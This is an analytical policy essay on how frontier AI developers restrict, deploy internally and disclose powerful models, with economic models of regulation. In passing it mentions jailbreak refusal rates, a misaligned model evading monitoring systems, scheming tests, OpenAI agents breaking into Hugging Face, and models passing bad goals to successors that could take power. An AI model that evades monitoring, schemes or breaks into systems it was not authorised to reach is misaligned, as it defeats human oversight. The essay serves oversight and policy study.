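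If a shortage of chips had been the only problem, Anthropic could have capped each customer's use without confining customers to security work. It also gave away $100 million in credits, enough at list prices for 4 trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. Still, the credits were limited, and demand after a general release might not have been. A shortage of chips could have made the restriction easier to accept, or affected how many partners Anthropic admitted.

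Anthropic charged a high price, as one would expect for a scarce product, but for two months it gave up revenue from the many firms willing to pay for help with ordinary programming. A company trying to profit from its pricing power would normally have sold to them too.

Protection against copying is a slightly better explanation, because developers who open thousands of fake accounts cannot easily get through a vetting process. But the partners included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which all develop AI models. Their presence makes copying less likely to have been the main concern, though it could still have been one, since contracts and reputations gave these companies reasons not to copy.

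On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological requests. Existing Mythos customers got Mythos 5, a version with some of those safeguards removed. This was close to the plan Anthropic had published nine weeks earlier. Neither scarce compute nor fear of copying would explain why the two groups got different safeguards.

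The evidence therefore suggests that security largely determined who got access and for what. It is weaker on timing, because Anthropic may also have obtained more chips between April and June. Anthropic's internal compute forecasts from March would help settle this, as would records of partners asking to use the model for other work.

Officials who read the system card closely in April could have foreseen the release of a public model with similar abilities and blocks on the most dangerous requests, though not that it would come in June.

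### One model with different safeguards

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, sold to different customers with different safeguards. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the personal website mythos.one, says Anthropic describes the later 5.1 versions this way. When a Fable 5.1 user makes a high-risk request about cybersecurity or the life sciences, the system declines it or passes it to one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. Mythos 5.1 relaxes these limits for vetted defenders and researchers.

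OpenAI also varies Astra's limits by user. Most users get the default safeguards, while the model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. A small group of testers first received access for advanced security work, and a programme called Daybreak Blue was to extend it to more defenders. OpenAI had begun piloting vetted access for security work in February 2026, when it first rated a model High in cybersecurity, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*.

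In October, Google likewise released Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users. As with Glasswing, the terms of a limited release offer clues to why the company limited it. A cap on how much customers may use the model suggests that compute is scarce, while restrictions on what they may do with it suggest concern about particular uses.

With this arrangement, a company can give another customer access to dangerous capabilities without training or releasing anything new. It can also withdraw that access quickly. Mythos 5 became unavailable in June because of US export controls, and Anthropic later restored it to a set of US organisations with the government's approval, according to notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Governments that track only new models would miss most of these changes in access, since the model's name and abilities stay the same.

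The public version still has the dangerous abilities, so its safety depends on its safeguards. An attacker who got past all of them would have something close to the restricted version. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other defences, such as separate classifiers that scan the conversation, would have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

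Safeguards also stop people with good reasons for asking. OpenAI warned that its checks could interrupt legitimate security work, long-running tasks and work that does not appear to involve cybersecurity. Vetting reduces these interruptions for approved customers, but the company then has to trust everyone in an approved organisation and trust the organisation to keep its passwords safe.

Officials who test a public model through an ordinary account measure its abilities and its safeguards together. To learn what vetted customers can do with the model, they need to test the version those customers use.

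### Restrictions by purpose and the Pentagon dispute

Usage policies cover much more than catastrophic risks. OpenAI, for example, removed political persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and now handles it through product rules and investigations of misuse. Glasswing partners had to follow Anthropic's usage policy as well as their special terms. But a policy records only what a company forbids or permits, and Anthropic's reports show that customers can break such rules on a large scale.

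The best-known conflict over such a rule is between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic accepted most military uses of Claude but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop the two exceptions.

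On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with defence contractors as well as its government contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for civilian agencies, also removed Claude from its government AI service.

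Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted the wording about lawful purposes, but said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It planned to enforce these limits partly by running the models in the cloud with its own safeguards.

Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and Hegseth's measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public statements. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it considered the case. Anthropic could therefore resume work with civilian agencies but remained shut out of Pentagon contracts. This split seems to have lasted into late 2026, when a headline in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens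 AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* mentioned both a Pentagon blacklist and an expanded deal between Anthropic and the GSA.

#### Who should decide on lawful government uses

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic authority. Congress makes the law, courts interpret it, and elected leaders and their appointees are responsible for military decisions. Voters cannot remove the head of a software company who forbids an operation that the law allows. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work when called on, and they may have to plan without it if the supplier can object to a particular mission or change the model so that it refuses.

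Anthropic argues that existing law does not account for what AI can do. Government agencies can buy data about people's movements and web browsing from commercial brokers. Analysts could never read all of it, but a model could combine it into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life, and this may be legal. The company objects to letting models choose weapons targets alone mainly because it considers current models too unreliable, and it does not want to supply a product that it thinks would endanger soldiers and civilians.

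The two sides are partly answering different questions. A government can have the sole right to decide which uses are lawful without every company having a duty to supply them, and if one company turns down a contract, the government can still buy elsewhere. The Pentagon's argument about reliability is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to discourage other firms from dealing with Anthropic.

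Anthropic's position has a weakness too. If a rival supplies a model for the work instead, the refusal may not change what happens to the public. Contract terms are also a poor substitute for legislation, because the company negotiates them in private, can revise them when its business needs change, and does not have to consult the people they are meant to protect. A law against mass analysis of purchased data would bind the government whichever model it used.

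#### What the company can see

A company cannot effectively restrict what customers use a model for if it cannot tell when they break the rules. When the model runs on the company's servers, the company may be able to scan requests and keep records. Anthropic could see, for example, that a Glasswing partner was developing an exploit, but it could not tell from the request alone whether the partner meant to demonstrate a flaw to the software's maker or to attack someone.

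The difficulty is greater with surveillance. Suppose an analyst asks a model to find links among 500 telephone numbers. The request might look the same whether the numbers come from a criminal investigation with a warrant or from a programme that works through the whole population 500 numbers at a time. The volume of requests might reveal the programme, but only to someone who could see all of them and knew where the data came from.

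A developer may be unable to see how its model is used on a classified network. Anthropic told the court in California that once Claude runs on a closed government system, the company cannot read what users type, change the model or switch it off remotely. Anthropic was answering the fear that it might interfere with a military operation, but these limits also mean it would have to learn of a forbidden use from the customer, a contractor or a leak.

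Cloud deployment, which OpenAI prefers, would give the company more control if the government let OpenAI's security-cleared staff examine the traffic. Those staff would see the requests and the model's answers, but not necessarily what officials did with them. For example, an agency could ask for a list of people who attended a protest and use it to plan road closures or to decide whom to investigate.

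## Uses inside the company that built the model

When a developer's own staff use its model, the company can record every request, which it may be unable to do on a customer's closed system.

Much of this internal work is programming. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. Staff also use models to run experiments, produce training data and evaluate other models. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI classified the output of its researchers' agents (models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps). Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August the agents were producing more in every category, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a tiny part of their output.

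Companies also use their models internally for work other than AI research. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that thousands of Google employees use Argon, the company's leading model at the time. Argon agents are helping to translate programs of more than 800,000 lines into another programming language, and the model found ways to free more than 300 tebibytes of memory in Google's data centres.

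### Fewer safeguards, wider permissions and no launch date

Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, according to Kwon and Casper. Because the users are employees, the company accepts more risk in return for a more useful tool. Google planned to give its own teams and some trusted outside defenders a version of Argon without cybersecurity guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. But internal rules can be strict. In August, OpenAI allowed work on Astra only in its more secure research environments.

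Internal and external use differ more in permissions than in safeguards. Outside customers send requests through an interface that the developer controls. A model used internally may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs and call on other models, and some employees can rewrite its standing instructions. A mistake or a malicious instruction can therefore affect the company's next model as well as the current task.

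Internal models also change more often. Developers sell models in fixed versions because customers build software around them and want them to behave the same way next month. Staff inside the company have less need for fixed versions. They might test a model in January, train it further on the company's own code in February and connect it to other models in March, by which time several variants are in use. Even if each change looks minor, together they make the January test a poor guide to how the models behave.

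Internal use may also have no launch date. Researchers try a model on a few tasks, then on more, until their work depends on it. A rule that requires a safety test before deployment works well for a product with a release date, but when use grows gradually, it is hard to say when the test is due.

According to Kwon and Casper, internal use produces none of the signals that outside use does. If a coding model began deleting customers' files, the customers would complain publicly, journalists would call the company, and rivals would test the model to see what had gone wrong. If the same model deleted files on the developer's own servers, only employees would notice, and they would normally tell a manager.

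"None" is a fair description of ordinary use, though an accident can spread beyond the company, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Inside the company, the signs can be obvious. At OpenAI, the number of posts fell in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because so few people came. Outsiders know about these changes because OpenAI chose to publish them.

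### How much companies use their own models

Companies usually have a model for weeks or months before the public does. Anthropic's staff had broad access to Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced its release to selected partners, and 15 weeks before the public got a model of the same class. Delaney and Acharya (2025) wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release.

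Google opened Argon to the public in mid-October 2026. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said in a recorded discussion that the company would be a couple of models further on by the time the video came out, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. The article also gives figures from Google DeepMind's safety report on Argon. These figures and others from Anthropic and OpenAI give some idea of how much work the models do, but they measure very different things.

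| Company and figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: about 4 times | Technical staff's own estimate of their productivity with Mythos Preview, compared with using no AI |
| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, mid-August | Agents' total running time in the research organisation, in eight-hour days, compared with human working time |
| OpenAI: over $600 a day, mid-August | Model use by the median researcher, at the prices customers pay |
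| Google DeepMind: over 75% | Share of production code written by AI |
| Google DeepMind: 11.9% in September, 7.5% in April | Share of proposed code changes that staff delegated entirely to an agent |
| Google DeepMind: about 88% | Share of code changes that still needed human editing |
| Google DeepMind: 0.118 points a month since April, 0.091 before | Rate at which Gemini models improved on an internal index of 92 tests |

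AI can write three quarters of the code while people remain involved in almost nine changes out of ten, because a change with even one human correction doesn't count as fully delegated. OpenAI similarly found that, over the six months before its September report, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

The running time of agents is an even weaker guide to progress. Three agents that spend a day on failed attempts add as much running time as three that spend it solving the problem. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any other month since records began in January 2025, but it had much more compute by then, so agents don't account for the whole increase.

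A simple calculation shows how Anthropic's fourfold gain could less than double the pace of its research. Suppose staff work takes up a share f of the time a project needs, and the rest goes on waiting for experiments to run. If staff work becomes four times as fast and the waiting stays the same, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/4).

When f is one half, the project goes 1.6 times as fast. It goes twice as fast only when f reaches two thirds. Real projects don't match these figures exactly, since staff can do other work while they wait, but OpenAI still expects that the tasks that are hardest to automate will increasingly determine how fast projects go.

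Google DeepMind found no significant overall acceleration in progress. Its index rose faster after April, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and compute. The assessment also drew on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that all the large developers increasingly rely on broad judgements of this kind, and thinks such judgements work only if a company keeps to the spirit of its rules.

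Brin, by contrast, said that Google was entering a phase of recursive self-improvement, in which Gemini models help to create their successors. The two accounts are compatible, because a model can help to build the next one without yet making the whole process measurably faster. Officials can use the figures on code and agents to judge how widely a company uses its model, and the index to watch for runaway progress.

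### Which models count as internally deployed

Any rule about internal use needs to define it, and researchers disagree about the definition. Stix and colleagues count a system only if it is available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, instead count any model that performs "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. Their list covers AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the infrastructure on which the company develops and runs its models.

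Suppose a company has two models. It sells the first to the public, and its own staff also use it to write most of the training code for the next generation. It keeps the second private and uses it only to trade shares with its spare cash. Under the exclusive definition, the company would report the trading model but not the one its staff use to build the next generation. Under Charnock and colleagues' definition, it would do the reverse.

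Charnock and colleagues have the better argument when the concern is a flawed model in the training process. Such a model can damage its successor whether or not outsiders can buy it, but the exclusive definition would drop it from the reports on the day it went on sale, even if nothing inside the company had changed. Anthropic, for example, both sells Claude and uses it in this way, to work on its own code.

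The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Stix and colleagues' definition applies to systems rather than models. A public model with special instructions and access to private code could count as a separate system that only the developer has. But a company would have some freedom to decide when two configurations differ enough to be separate systems.

Charnock and colleagues accept that unreleased models carry risks because outsiders struggle to judge what a thief could do with one. They also expect almost all such models to perform privileged tasks, and so to meet their definition. That is likely for a company's best general-purpose model. The trading model is an exception, and trading is one of the fields where secrecy is most profitable. A government that wants to anticipate uses, as well as prevent accidents in AI research, would need to ask about both models.

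### What developers could disclose

Charnock and colleagues drew up a list of questions for developers to answer whenever their internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. The public would get an outline of the answers, while regulators and trusted outside experts would get the details. Some laws already require reports on internal use but leave much of their content unspecified.

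| Group | What a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and where their abilities differ; scores on tests relevant to automating AI research; the share of internal computing they use |
| Usage | The kinds of task they do; how long they work without human steering; how much of the change to training systems a human expert reviews, and by what method |
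| Safeguards | Monitoring and other controls; attempts to defeat those controls; results of tests for misaligned behaviour and for how easily people can monitor the model |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules for staff; who has access; which behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond; how it reviews its practices |

The commercial objection to disclosing capabilities is that rivals could learn of a new model long before its release, or work out a company's research strategy from how it divides its compute. If they saw a company shift towards internal work, they might also speed up their own. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators and auditors first and the public after a short delay, and giving broad summaries instead of exact amounts of compute. Where even a summary could encourage a race, only regulators or outsiders under a confidentiality agreement would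 see it.

Information about how a company uses its model could give competitors an idea for a new use, or attract criticism if people learned that models work unsupervised for long periods. Charnock and colleagues would let companies publish general descriptions, such as "coding assistance", and show the details to trusted outsiders. Anthropic did this when it shared internal material with METR, an independent evaluator, for a review of sabotage risks. Charnock and colleagues concede that a regulator may still dislike what it reads, but think the company gains by finding such problems early. Their proposal deals better with criticism than with new uses, because a phrase like "coding assistance" protects a company's idea only by telling the public very little.

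The main concern about disclosing safeguards is security, because a description of a monitoring system can help a hacker or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore argue that companies can usually safely publish the training methods that shape a model's behaviour, but should share details of the systems that catch violations only through secure channels. Outside scrutiny can strengthen those systems. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities.

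Disclosing governance practices carries less risk of copying or attack, but it can expose weak management. A company that has to publish its failings may stop looking for them, and one with mediocre rules may point to a rival whose rules are worse. Charnock and colleagues respond that outside reviewers can keep their findings confidential, and that OpenAI has already published its procedures for monitoring internal agents and for staff to raise concerns.

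A shorter list, for companies unwilling to answer every question, has four priorities: what behaviour the company monitors and how it plans to respond, how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to training systems human experts review. The answers would help a regulator judge the risk of an accident. The list omits the question about which tasks the models do, so a company could answer all four without revealing a new use.

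Regulators would also have trouble checking the answers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later show that their claims were false. This deters companies only if someone eventually discovers the truth. Giving outsiders access to the models is a stronger check. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk report.

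### Proposals to limit internal use

Some proposals would restrict internal use as well as reveal it. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test a model for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, before their own staff use it. They also recommend that companies give different employees different levels of access, assign a team to supervise internal use day to day, and have a separate board oversee the main decisions.

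On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined legislation that would go further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence*. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or deploying it internally. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees. After developing a powerful new model, a company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop a more advanced one. Amodei wants this delay to keep people involved in AI development.

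Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Representative Ro Khanna earlier announced a bill against self-improving AI.

A waiting period would be hard to define. A company could obey it while its researchers used the new model to answer email, but it is less clear whether they could ask the model why an experiment had failed. The list of privileged tasks would be a reasonable starting point for deciding which uses to cover. Legislators would also have to say when a model that changes every week becomes a new one, and whether the period starts when training ends or when staff first use the model.

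Enforcement would depend heavily on people inside the company, since outsiders would see no sign of a breach. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the embedded evaluators but says developers have so far not given them full employee access, because even a company with nothing to hide has intellectual property to protect.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests that a waiting period would push research towards older models without stopping it. After the company restricted Astra, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in a week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop and implies that the total fell by only about 2%. The figures cover one week at one company, and they measure training experiments rather than Astra's work as a research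 assistant. How much time society gained from a wait would depend on how much better the new model was than the older ones.

### The gap between companies and the public

Most restrictions so far have delayed public release without limiting internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) argues that this may do more harm than good. In its simplified account, a company first uses a model internally to develop a stronger one. If the first model has bad goals or serves only a few people, it can pass those goals or that loyalty on to its successor. By the time a successor capable of taking power is ready for release, it may be too late to intervene. Delaying release doesn't prevent this internal use, and it leaves the public and most officials knowing less about what AI can do.

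A fixed delay also matters more if progress speeds up. Let U(T) be the factor by which the best internal model speeds up research at time T. Outsiders whose models are d months behind get U(T − d), so insiders have an advantage of U(T) / U(T − d). This ratio stays constant if U grows by the same percentage every month, and rises if that percentage rises.

The essay *Model access for third-parties* applies this to a forecast of software research. In June 2028, insiders work 2.8 times as fast as they would without AI. The figure for outsiders, who are three months behind, is a guess of 2 times. By May 2029, the figures are 1,700 for insiders and 84 for outsiders, so the insiders' advantage has grown from a factor of 1.4 to about 20. According to the essay, these figures probably overstate the difference, because outsiders will often work in fields where AI helps less. Google DeepMind's lack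 of measurable acceleration is also a reason not to assume the forecast describes 2026.

The same essay points out that releasing a model does not necessarily give outsiders the same access as the developer's staff. Outsiders may still face stricter safeguards, high prices or limits on use, and may be unable to train the model for their own work as staff can.

Delaying a release does give defenders time to prepare for abilities that attackers will soon have, a period Delaney and Acharya call an "adaptation buffer". Project Glasswing is good evidence for this, since its partners found thousands of serious software flaws before a similar model went on general sale. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but argues that limited releases are a poor substitute for showing everyone what a model can do. The buffer works best where outsiders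 have something specific to fix, such as faulty software. It is less clear what they could fix while a company automates its own research, especially if they do not know it is happening.

The essay therefore supports delaying public release only if development and internal use slow down too. For models close to automating AI research, it favors releasing them before using them for that research. A waiting period like Amodei's could have a similar effect. If a 90-day wait had begun when Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview widely, the Glasswing partners would have had the model for almost seven weeks before Anthropic could use it to build a successor. But early release could help rivals with AI research, which the essay considers perhaps the greatest drawback of releasing a model. A rule that bound only the model's developer would let competitors use the model for AI research during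 the wait, unless the developer blocked such requests, as Anthropic has begun trying to do.

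## How unequal information changes what companies deploy and disclose

A waiting period like Amodei's would work only if officials knew that a company had a new model and what its staff were doing with it. Economists treat these as separate problems, called hidden facts and hidden actions.

A hidden fact is something already true that one side knows and the other doesn't, such as whether a model can break into a bank's network. A hidden action is something one side does without the other seeing, such as using the model to pick insurance claims to refuse, or switching off a monitoring system to save compute. Car insurers face both problems. They can ask for an eye test before selling a policy, but the test won't show how fast the customer drives afterwards. So some fit a device that records speed, and many make the driver pay part of any claim.

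*Governing AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar distinction in delegated work. The agent may know more than the client before the client hires it, and may still know more after it has acted. Tests and checked documents can uncover hidden facts about a powerful model, and the results stay useful until the model changes. Hidden actions require ongoing measures, such as usage records, resident inspectors, protection for staff who report wrongdoing, or penalties large enough to deter misconduct even when nobody is monitoring the company.

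### Why silence should give a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, sellers will reveal hidden facts without being forced to. Buyers treat silence as bad news, so sellers with good news will share it.

Suppose four companies have models with safety levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each knows its own level and can prove it for free. Customers value a company at its true level if it discloses, and at the average of all the silent companies if it doesn't. If all four stay silent, customers value each at 2.5, so the companies at levels 3 and 4 gain by disclosing. The average of the remaining two is 1.5, so the company at level 2 discloses as well. Only the company at level 1 is still silent, so customers know its level too. Economists call this unravelling.

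A cost of disclosure can stop it partway. If disclosing costs 0.6, the companies drop out of the silent group more slowly.

| Silent companies | Value of staying silent | Who gains by paying 0.6 to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2.5 | Company 4, which keeps 3.4 (company 3 would keep only 2.4) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.0 | Company 3, which keeps 2.4 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | Nobody (company 2 would keep only 1.4) |

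Companies 4 and 3 disclose, while companies 2 and 1 stay silent. Customers now rate company 1, the least safe, half a point too high and company 2 half a point too low.

The result also depends on what customers expect. If customers assumed from the start that any silent company was at level 1, company 2 would pay to disclose, because 1.4 is better than 1. A regulator could encourage disclosure by announcing that it will treat a missing test result as the worst possible result.

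### Where the argument fails for AI

Companies in the example can stay silent but can't lie, whereas real claims about AI are often hard to check. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) applies a 1973 theory by the economist Michael Spence, in which a claim is convincing only if it is harder to make when it is false. Generative AI has made it easy for anyone to produce sophisticated technical prose, so investors struggle to tell real AI expertise from invented expertise. The study concerns companies that exaggerate their use of AI, but a developer's description of its own safeguards can be just as easy to write.

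Test scores are harder to make up than written claims, but outsiders often can't reproduce them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed what 13 AI developers make public. Twelve had published results of capability tests, but only two had released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None had adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the model's training data, and such overlap can inflate scores.

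A developer may also not know its own model's level. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge in training, and that no set of tests anticipates every failure. A company may therefore be silent simply because it has nothing to report. Suppose disclosure is free again, but there are many companies at each level and half of them have never run the tests. Those that know they are at level 4 or 3 disclose. Two thirds of the silent companies are now untested, which raises the value of silence to about 2.17. A company that knows it is at level 2 therefore stays silent.

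When disclosure harms a company, it often does so by helping rivals, supporting a lawsuit or prompting a government to intervene. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) found that developers who declined to answer generally had the information but did not want to publish it, citing reasons such as legal exposure and trade secrets. In the 2025 edition, Anthropic's entry described the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 questions. Google argued that exact computing figures, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. Companies have another reason to withhold information when it reflects badly on them. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to publish successful attempts to defeat their safeguards.

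Every audience in the example wants a high number, but a developer's audiences want different things. A model that can find flaws in any bank's software would attract security firms, but it could also prompt a regulator to step in. So when a developer doesn't disclose what its model can do, officials can't tell whether the company is hiding a weakness or a strength.

### What companies disclose in practice

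*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) predicts that when disclosure is voluntary, suppliers will publish their best test results and say less about limitations and safety risks. The index is consistent with this prediction. At release, 12 of the 13 developers published results from pre-release capability tests, but only 4 published results from pre-release risk tests.

Wan and colleagues produce the index by scoring each developer's main model on 100 yes-or-no questions. Thirty-four questions concern the resources used to build the model, 30 the model itself and its release, and 36 its use and effects. The team contacted 23 companies. Seven supplied their own reports, down from 14 the year before, and the team compiled reports on six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed on 89% of them. The companies could then correct or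 add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Scores were especially low on usage data and impact. Usage data covers how much customers use a model and for what kinds of task. Impact covers who the users are and which products rely on the model, and includes, for example, a question about the five largest government contracts.

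| Developer | Usage data | Impact | Rules on acceptable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 100% | 86% | 80% |
| IBM | 80% | 86% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 60% | 29% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 14% | 60% |
| Amazon | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Google | 0% | 29% | 80% |
| Meta | 0% | 14% | 40% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Average of all 13 | 25% | 29% | 69% |

Companies are much more willing to publish their rules for using their models than information about how customers actually use them. No company gave detailed figures for how much people used its main model. A company can get a high disclosure score while telling readers little about use, because the scoring team generally gives credit to a developer that admits it lacks some information and names who has it. IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, both said they lacked key information about how their customers use their models.

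Some of the pattern fits Grossman's and Milgrom's theories. Developers that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Business customers take on some of a model's risks and can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't answer questions. But all four business-focused developers wrote their own reports, compared with only two of the seven mixed ones, and companies that wrote their own generally scored about twice as high as those that didn't. The reporting method may therefore explain much of the difference. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were all near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a very high one.

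The average in 2024 was 58, but the apparent steep decline is hard to interpret because 55 of the 100 questions were new in 2025 and the team assessed a different group of companies. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) also advises caution for this reason. Particular answers are better evidence of a decline. For example, OpenAI named its compute provider in 2024 but not in 2025.

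Outsiders have few ways to find the missing information themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so hardly any independent researchers could afford to build a comparable one to check a company's claims. Several governments have introduced disclosure rules, but Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to tell how useful they will be.

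### Effects on what companies deploy

Unequal information affects deployment as well as disclosure. Suppose a company could earn 100 by selling a model and 90 by using it privately. If a sale carries a 50% chance that a regulator intervenes at a cost of 30, selling is worth 85 on average, so the company uses the model privately. A government makes that choice more likely if it watches public releases more closely while ignoring private use.

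Regulation can create such an imbalance. Kwon and Casper examined a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025 that would let regulators demand code, data and model weights, but enforce the rules only after a company had released a system to outsiders. Officials would also have to know which company to ask before they could demand information. Kwon and Casper call this problem circular, because regulators would need the information to begin the oversight that would let them obtain it. California's law does cover internal use, but even it does not provide for a register of the developers it applies to. Companies that depend on sales probably have less incentive to use models privately. Anthropic, with its large compute commitments, would need a much higher private return than the one in the example.

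#### Releasing before the rules arrive

A rule that covers only new releases gives companies a reason to release models before it takes effect. They usually have time, because major legislation takes years while models improve month by month. Clear cases are hard to identify because a company rushing to release before a rule takes effect is usually also trying to release before its rivals.

Developers also differ in how dangerous they think their models are, and a regulator cannot observe what they believe. Suppose the regulator charges developers for any harm their models cause, and two developers have similar models. Each model would produce benefits worth 30, all of which its developer would collect as revenue. The first developer expects harm of 10 and releases its model, while the second expects harm of 50 and does not. If the actual harm is 40, the first developer has released a model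 that does more harm than good. A higher charge might have prevented the release, but the regulator doesn't know which developer is more optimistic.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) analyse this problem formally and find that such charges cannot achieve the best outcome for society. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a model can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial, then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw it. This achieves the best outcome in their model because the decision rests on new evidence rather than the developer's beliefs. In practice, a trial would reveal only the uses that participants try, and the developer would first have to submit the model.

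Early release is sometimes the right choice. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) models a technology that attackers can also use. Depending on the costs and benefits, the best policy may be to withhold it, give some users access first, or release it to everyone at once. A longer head start for the first users tends to go with stronger liability, because liability can influence behavior while attackers are still shut out. But if wide availability is valuable enough, it can justify both a shorter head start and weaker liability.

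#### Too much caution and too little

Unclear rules can make companies too cautious. A company that doesn't know where a regulator will draw the line may drop a harmless use because a dispute would cost more than the use could earn. Companies would tend to first drop uses that earn little and carry some legal risk, such as a service that explains benefit decisions to claimants.

Clear rules can also exclude safe products if the regulator can see only test results. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* when a regulator can deter every company that breaks a requirement without deterring any that meets it. In their model, each company pays an entry fee and receives a licence whose value depends on the company's test results. Suppose the fee is 10 and the licence is worth 30 if the model passes a test and nothing if it fails. A company with an unsafe model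 that passes 20% of the time expects the licence to be worth 6, less than the fee, so it stays out. A company with a safe model that passes 90% of the time expects 27, so it enters, and the regulator has separated the two without seeing inside either model.

This works only for some requirements. Singh and colleagues prove that perfect separation is possible exactly when the non-compliant patterns of test results form a closed, convex set. Convexity means that any random mixture of two non-compliant patterns is also non-compliant. Many ordinary rules fail this condition, such as a requirement that the error rate be below 15% for both younger and older applicants.

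| What the company offers | Errors, younger applicants | Errors, older applicants | Meets the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 4% | No |
| Model B | 4% | 20% | No |
| A or B, chosen at random for each request | 12% | 12% | Yes |

A company could get a licence by mixing two models that each break the rule, without improving either. If the regulator tightened the requirement to exclude the mixture, it would also exclude an honest company whose single model has a 12% error rate for both groups. Checklists are especially prone to this problem because failing any one item makes a company non-compliant, and the combined set of failures is usually not convex, which means a mixture of two failing models can pass.

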